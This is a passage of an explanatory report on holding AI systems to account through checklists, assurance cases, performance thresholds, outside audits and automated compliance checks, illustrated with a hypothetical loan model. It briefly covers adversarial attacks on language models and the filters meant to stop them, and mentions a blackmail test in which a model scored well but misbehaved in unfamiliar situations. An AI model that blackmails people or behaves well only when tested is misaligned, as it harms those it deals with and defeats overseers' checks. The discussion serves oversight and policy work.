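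New York City's law on AI hiring tools changed some employers' behaviour even without enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using automated tools altogether. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters can discriminate too and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.

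On paper, Local Law 144 is stricter than ALTAI because it requires an outside auditor and a measured result. It achieved little because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them, no result counted as a failure, and the city rarely checked. This is strong evidence against laws with those weaknesses, but not against mandatory audits in general.

### Why a checklist worked in surgery

The best evidence for checklists comes from hospitals. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on a trial of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to New Delhi. Surgical teams using it pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. They confirm the patient's identity, check that they have given any necessary antibiotics, count the sponges and introduce themselves.

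The Canadian province of Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared operations at 101 of those hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted one.

| | Eight-city study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | About 7,700 | About 215,700 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
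| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the checklist is very unlikely to have halved deaths there, though it may still have had a useful benefit.

Part of the difference probably comes from the eight-city study. It had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes, including the presence of researchers. Its patients also had more to gain. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four sites in poorer countries, but only from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in richer ones, and the smaller drop could be chance. Still, in a Norwegian trial with a stronger design, published in 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to different surgical specialties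 in random order, and the complication rate fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. In the eight-city study, local teams trained staff and recorded whether they carried out six basic safety measures. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but the province required no standard team training and relied on the hospitals' own reports. In a commentary on the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suggested that the checklist probably failed because many teams did not really use it. A hospital could report near-perfect compliance even if a nurse ticked the boxes while everyone else carried on working.

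Surgical checklists also have an advantage over ALTAI because most of their items name a specific action, often with a known benefit, and others in the room can see whether it was done. For example, giving antibiotics shortly before an incision helps prevent infection. An AI team can confirm that it has "measures" against attacks without saying what they are, and nobody else can tell from that answer whether the measures work.

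AI teams may still benefit from a checklist that makes them stop and talk, as surgeons do before an incision. In 2020 Michael Madaio and colleagues described designing a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Many efforts to make AI fairer depended on individuals who happened to care. Practitioners thought a checklist could make this work official and give those individuals more authority to raise concerns. They wanted it to prompt discussion and fit into their existing workflow, but worried that colleagues would treat it as box-ticking, especially if their company rewarded only speed.

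Morley and colleagues similarly suggest putting ethical questions into project management software such as Jira, so that an ethics review becomes as routine as a code review. When engineers first set up SHAP for the loan model, the software could prompt them to state which comparison population they had chosen. If the question came just before release, they would have more reason to defend their choice.

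Madaio and colleagues studied what practitioners wanted from a checklist but did not test whether using one made their products fairer. Researchers could test this by assigning a checklist at random to some of a company's teams and comparing their models with those of the other teams. For lending, they could count how many refusal letters gave the true main reason and how many applicants could get approved by splitting a debt.

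## What could replace or repair the checklist?

Checklists mostly record the steps a team took, so reformers have made four main proposals for getting evidence of results. In an assurance case, the provider must argue from evidence that its system is good enough for a particular use. A performance threshold is a result the system must achieve. In an independent audit, an outsider checks the system. Compliance as code turns legal duties into software tests that run automatically. The proposals differ most in which findings would stop the provider from releasing the loan model.

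### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. Safety engineers have written them for decades. After explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring one for each offshore installation. Makers of trains, military aircraft and cars use them too.

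An assurance case starts with one claim, which the writer divides into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. In a common format called Goal Structuring Notation, the writer also describes the setting and justifies the choice of evidence. Many cases also list counterclaims, or reasons the argument might be wrong. A provider filling in ALTAI can say that it monitors accuracy and move on, but in an assurance case it would have to explain why the monitoring would reveal a problem in time.

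Suppose the provider claims that the loan model's refusals will stay accurate in a downturn and that the bank will still be able to explain them. A short case for this claim might look like the one below, where the figures for reliable borrowers come from the recession test described earlier and the other results are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Counterclaim |
|---|---|---|
| The model won't refuse many more people who would repay | It would have refused 4.5% of reliable borrowers before the last recession, compared with 4.3% in a normal year | The next recession may affect different jobs and regions |
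| The bank will notice if refusals become less accurate | Staff compare predicted and actual defaults every month | The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid |
| Refusal letters name the true main reason | Engineers planted known rules in test models, and the explanations found them in 95 of 100 cases | The real model may be harder to explain than the test models |
| Applicants can use the reasons to dispute a mistake | In a trial, 40 of 50 volunteers found an error planted in a file | Real applicants may have less time and help |

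The weakest part of the case is the claim that the bank will notice a problem. The bank monitors only people who received loans, but the case is about people who didn't. The bank could fill the gap by lending €2,000 each to 50 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse. If 60% of them defaulted, the bank would lose up to €60,000 and would know the true share only to within about 14 percentage points. It would also have left 30 people with debts they couldn't repay. A supervisor might reasonably decide that this test would do too much harm, but the case at least shows what evidence is missing.

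The wording of the main claim matters as much as the evidence. Of the people the model would have refused, 50% defaulted in the normal year and 60% in the recession, so by this measure its refusals became more accurate. It would also have approved three times as many future defaulters in the recession, but a claim about refusals alone would still be true. A provider could therefore write an honest, well-supported case for a model that loses the bank a lot of money.

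In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) sketch two assurance cases for systems built on language models. For a system that translates computer code, the evidence includes tests that the translated program still does the same thing, and checks for common weaknesses that would let an attacker insert commands into a database. The researchers include the counterclaim that an attacker might switch between contexts or use complicated inputs that the safeguards don't cover.

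The other case is for tasks in ordinary language, where harm is harder to define and test. It relies on filters that block suspicious characters, reject text that a language model scores as improbable, or reword a prompt before it reaches the model. The researchers expect some attacks to succeed anyway. They judge a case by how well its owners deal with each new attack, so the owners have to keep revising it.

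An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, explains why the format suits the AI Act. It identifies 23 duties related to safety, security or robustness, 15 of which fall on providers of high-risk systems. Many contain undefined words such as "suitable" or "effective", so a provider has to argue that its measures meet those terms. The paper states that people still have to build these arguments by hand, and it leaves experimental evaluation to future work. Both papers show that engineers can write such a case for a language model, but neither shows that writing one makes the model safer.

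The main objection to assurance cases is that the writer usually wants the claim to be true. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had failed to identify the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had treated the case largely as paperwork. An assurance case can become a long checklist in this way. The risk is smaller if someone other than the provider writes the counterclaims and has a reason to find good ones.

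### Performance thresholds

A regulator can set a minimum score for a system's performance instead of judging arguments about it. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues had tested it in a trial that enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. They decided in advance that the system had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of the others. It detected 87% and cleared 91%.

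This worked because the developers had defined one task, an independent centre could establish the right answers, and the minimums covered both kinds of mistake. A threshold that covers only one is easy to meet in a harmful way. Suppose a supervisor requires the loan model to refuse at least 60% of future defaulters in the recession test. The current version manages 50%. The provider could improve the model, or it could simply tell the bank to refuse anyone with an estimated risk above 7% instead of 10%. The results might be:

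| Measure | Limit of 10% | Limit of 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 50.0% (60 of 120) | 65.0% (78 of 120) |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 4.5% (40 of 880) | 12.5% (110 of 880) |
| Correct decisions | 90.0% | 84.8% |

The version with the lower limit passes, but the model is no better at telling defaulters from other people, and another 70 reliable borrowers go without a loan. A second threshold, for reliable borrowers, would prevent this particular trick. The general problem is that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to optimise it, which economists call Goodhart's law.

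A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to what a regulator cares about. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues studied whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general ability. They combined each language model's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely these scores correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was high for many of the benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher benchmark score as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing".

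Such benchmarks are still useful despite their finding, because people benefit from truthful answers whatever produces them. The finding also didn't apply to every danger. More capable models tended to know more that could help someone build a weapon, so they became less safe on that measure. But the finding does affect how a regulator should write a threshold. Suppose an update raises the loan model's accuracy from 90% to 94% on clean forms and from 80% to 84% on forms with typing errors. The new version would pass a minimum of 82% for forms with errors, even though errors still lower its accuracy by ten points. A regulator that cares about resistance to errors should also limit how far accuracy can drop between clean forms and forms with errors.

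Anthropic's blackmail test later added to these doubts by showing that a model can learn to do well on a test and still misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Regulators can respond by keeping test material secret and replacing it often. This is feasible for chatbots, since people can write new prompts every month. It is much harder when the test material comes from past recessions, because few have happened and the provider may already have trained its model on the records.

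### Independent audits

An outside auditor could run secret tests and look for tricks that a fixed threshold misses, depending on what the provider lets the auditor see. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that access to a model's outputs alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. They distinguished it from access to the model's internals, such as its adjustable numbers, and from access to information about how the company built and tested it. For the loan model, the difference might be:

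| What the auditor can use | What the auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the model fails on recession records, and whether splitting a debt wins approval |
| The model's internals | Which edits would change a score most, and whether the model infers a customer's ethnicity from other facts |
| Documents, data and staff | Whether the provider left some borrowers out of the training data, or ran a test and didn't report the result |

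If an application form contains only twenty facts, an auditor who can submit unlimited imaginary applications may learn most of what matters from the outputs. But a large language model accepts so many inputs that an auditor can try only a tiny share of them. Access to the model's internals lets auditors mount stronger attacks and retrain a copy to check whether safeguards merely hide a dangerous ability. Companies worry that auditors could leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the company's premises or through an interface that runs their analyses without handing over the model.

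On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it covers large developers, with nearly the same size thresholds as the California and New York laws. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted version of the report and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

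Some of these rules address weaknesses that undermined New York City's hiring audits. Auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. They receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law also requires auditors to be independent, but the developer still chooses and pays them, so an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient.

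The harder problem is who sets the audit criteria. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the law's obligations generally, but DLA Piper (2026) describes a narrower one that covers the section on safety frameworks. Under that section, developers write the frameworks themselves, including the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those cover how to conduct an audit, not how much risk is acceptable. An auditor in Illinois may therefore have to compare a developer's conduct mainly with the developer's own promises, whereas a financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules that other people wrote.

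The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the audits as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes are "actually operating as intended". This would be progress, since an auditor could discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But a process can operate as intended and still be too weak. For example, a framework might require engineers to spend only one afternoon attacking a model, and a developer that did so would have complied.

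The federal arrangement leaves even more to the companies. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

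In December the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee review compliance |

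Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Oddly, the companies will also hire them a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. They know the technology better than anyone else, and early standards from them may be more practical than a regulator's. But they also bear the cost of a strict standard, so they have an interest in choosing one that all six already meet.

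The accord's wording is weakest on the board's task. Each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord could still produce results sooner than Illinois, where the first compulsory audits are more than a year away. A company that has already given an outside auditor access will also find it harder to argue that audits are impractical.

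### Compliance as code

Annual audits can miss changes between visits. Software companies already run automatic tests whenever they change a program, and can block the new version if a test fails. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) proposes adding legal requirements to these tests. It turns parts of the AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks and records each result with the relevant article of the Act.

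They tried the checks on two systems that companies were using. One was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field, drawing on 84,000 documents and answering 12,000 questions a day. Its owners rebuilt the document collection every week without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the share of answers with invented content from 3.2% to 7.1%, although the language model hadn't changed. An automatic check flagged the first rebuild, which someone filling in an annual checklist could easily have missed, because the collection's digital fingerprint no longer matched the one on file.

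A team of lawyers and engineers had found eight problems with the chatbot in 72 hours. The automatic checks found the same eight in 18 hours, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures. The checks also reproduced all four manual findings on the second system, which wrote marketing text. This is encouraging evidence that software can take over much of the routine work. But it covers only two systems, and comparing the checks with a manual audit can't reveal problems that both missed.

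Some of the 43 checks are still checklist items. One passes if the developer of the underlying language model has published a summary of its training data in a form that software can read. That check is faster than a person, but it proves no more than a truthful "yes" would. Others do measure results. For robustness, Paul and Nandy calculate the minimum score T from three numbers:

$$T=\max(F,\;B-d)$$

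B is the performance that the provider claims in its technical documentation, d is the largest loss it says it can tolerate, and F is a floor from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. Suppose the floor for refusing defaulters in a recession is 50%. A provider that claims 67% and tolerates a loss of 10 points has to reach 57%, so the loan model, which scores 50%, fails. If the provider had claimed 60% and tolerated a loss of 15 points, B − d would be 45%, the floor of 50% would apply, and the same model would pass. A provider can therefore make its test easier by claiming lower performance or tolerating a larger loss.

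Paul and Nandy respond that the software records all three numbers and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. This is clearly better than having an engineer hide a number in a program. But it doesn't settle what "appropriate" robustness means, and until a standard sets the minimum, the provider has to choose a benchmark for that too.

A precise rule can also hide a vague question. The chatbot's staff reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, and the software reported that this was far too few to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. If 5% of answers were bad, reviewing 59 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one, so 50 is nearly enough for that. Estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points might require reviewing about 385. Someone has to decide which of these the law's "effective" oversight requires before a programmer can write the check.

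Other researchers want to monitor explanations continuously. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes an "explainability debt" score, the share of a system's decisions for which no available method gives a good enough explanation. The quality rating combines how much of a prediction the eight most important SHAP features account for, whether SHAP and LIME agree, and whether explanations stay similar from week to week. In a year-long case study of a bank's fraud detection system, the score rose from 0.11 to 0.23 while the system's accuracy stayed at about 98%.

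The idea addresses a gap, since a bank could check its refusal letters once at release and never again. The case study gives it little support. Pathak states that the debt grew by 0.008 a week and that this made a breach of the limit predictable six months ahead. From the score of 0.17 in week 26, growth at that rate would have reached the limit of 0.25 in week 36. The score was 0.20 in week 39 and was under the limit at the audit in week 52. Growth over the year averaged about 0.002 a week.

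The score also doesn't measure faithfulness. SHAP and LIME could agree every week on a reason that the model didn't use, and the debt would stay low. Engineers who had to keep the score down might choose settings that make the two methods agree more often. To monitor its letters, a bank could instead take a sample each week, change the factor each letter names in the model's input, and check whether the model's score moved as the letter implied.

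Automated compliance therefore avoids the criticism of checklists only when a check measures something that matters to the people affected. Otherwise it produces the same weak evidence faster and more often. Paul and Nandy acknowledge the danger of misplaced confidence and warn that a pass "certifies only the criteria encoded". Their system also does not cover quality management or whether a system is high-risk, which people still have to judge.

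### What would stop a release?

The four proposals can lead to different decisions based on the same evidence. Suppose the provider is about to release the loan model, and the recession test shows that it rejects only 50% of the applicants who would default.

| Proposal | What would have to go wrong before a release stops | Would the score of 50% stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | The provider can't answer a serious counterclaim, and someone with authority rejects the case | Not with the claim above, which concerns only refusals |
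| Performance threshold of 60% | The score is below the minimum, and the law makes the minimum a condition of release | Yes |
| Annual audit, as in Illinois | No finding would be enough by itself | No, though the auditor might report a breach of the provider's own framework |
| Compliance as code | Any check that blocks a release fails | Yes if the provider's declared minimum is 57%, no if it is 50% |

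Illinois relies on publicity and penalties. Levi and colleagues report that the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if, for example, a developer skips the audit or doesn't publish the report. They don't mention any power to block a model. The accord makes the board committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems, so the decision to delay a release stays inside the company. Boards sometimes have good reasons to wait, such as the risk of lawsuits, but they also know what a delay would cost.

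Only a threshold and an automatic check stop a release without anyone having to make a difficult decision that day, which is useful when a launch date is close and everyone involved wants to meet it. The important decision happens earlier, when someone chooses the measure and the minimum. A provider that makes this choice itself can avoid a stop by setting a low minimum, so an outside body should at least set the minimum, and an auditor should run some tests the provider hasn't seen. The assurance case is most useful before the outside body and the auditor start work, because it makes people ask whether the chosen measure supports the claim they care about.

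An automatic stop can also do harm. If the version the bank already uses refuses only 45% of defaulters in the recession test, blocking a version that refuses 50% would leave the bank with the worse model. A supervisor could avoid this by comparing each new version with the one it would replace as well as with the minimum. It could then allow the better version on condition that the bank capped its monthly lending until the provider's model refused 60%.
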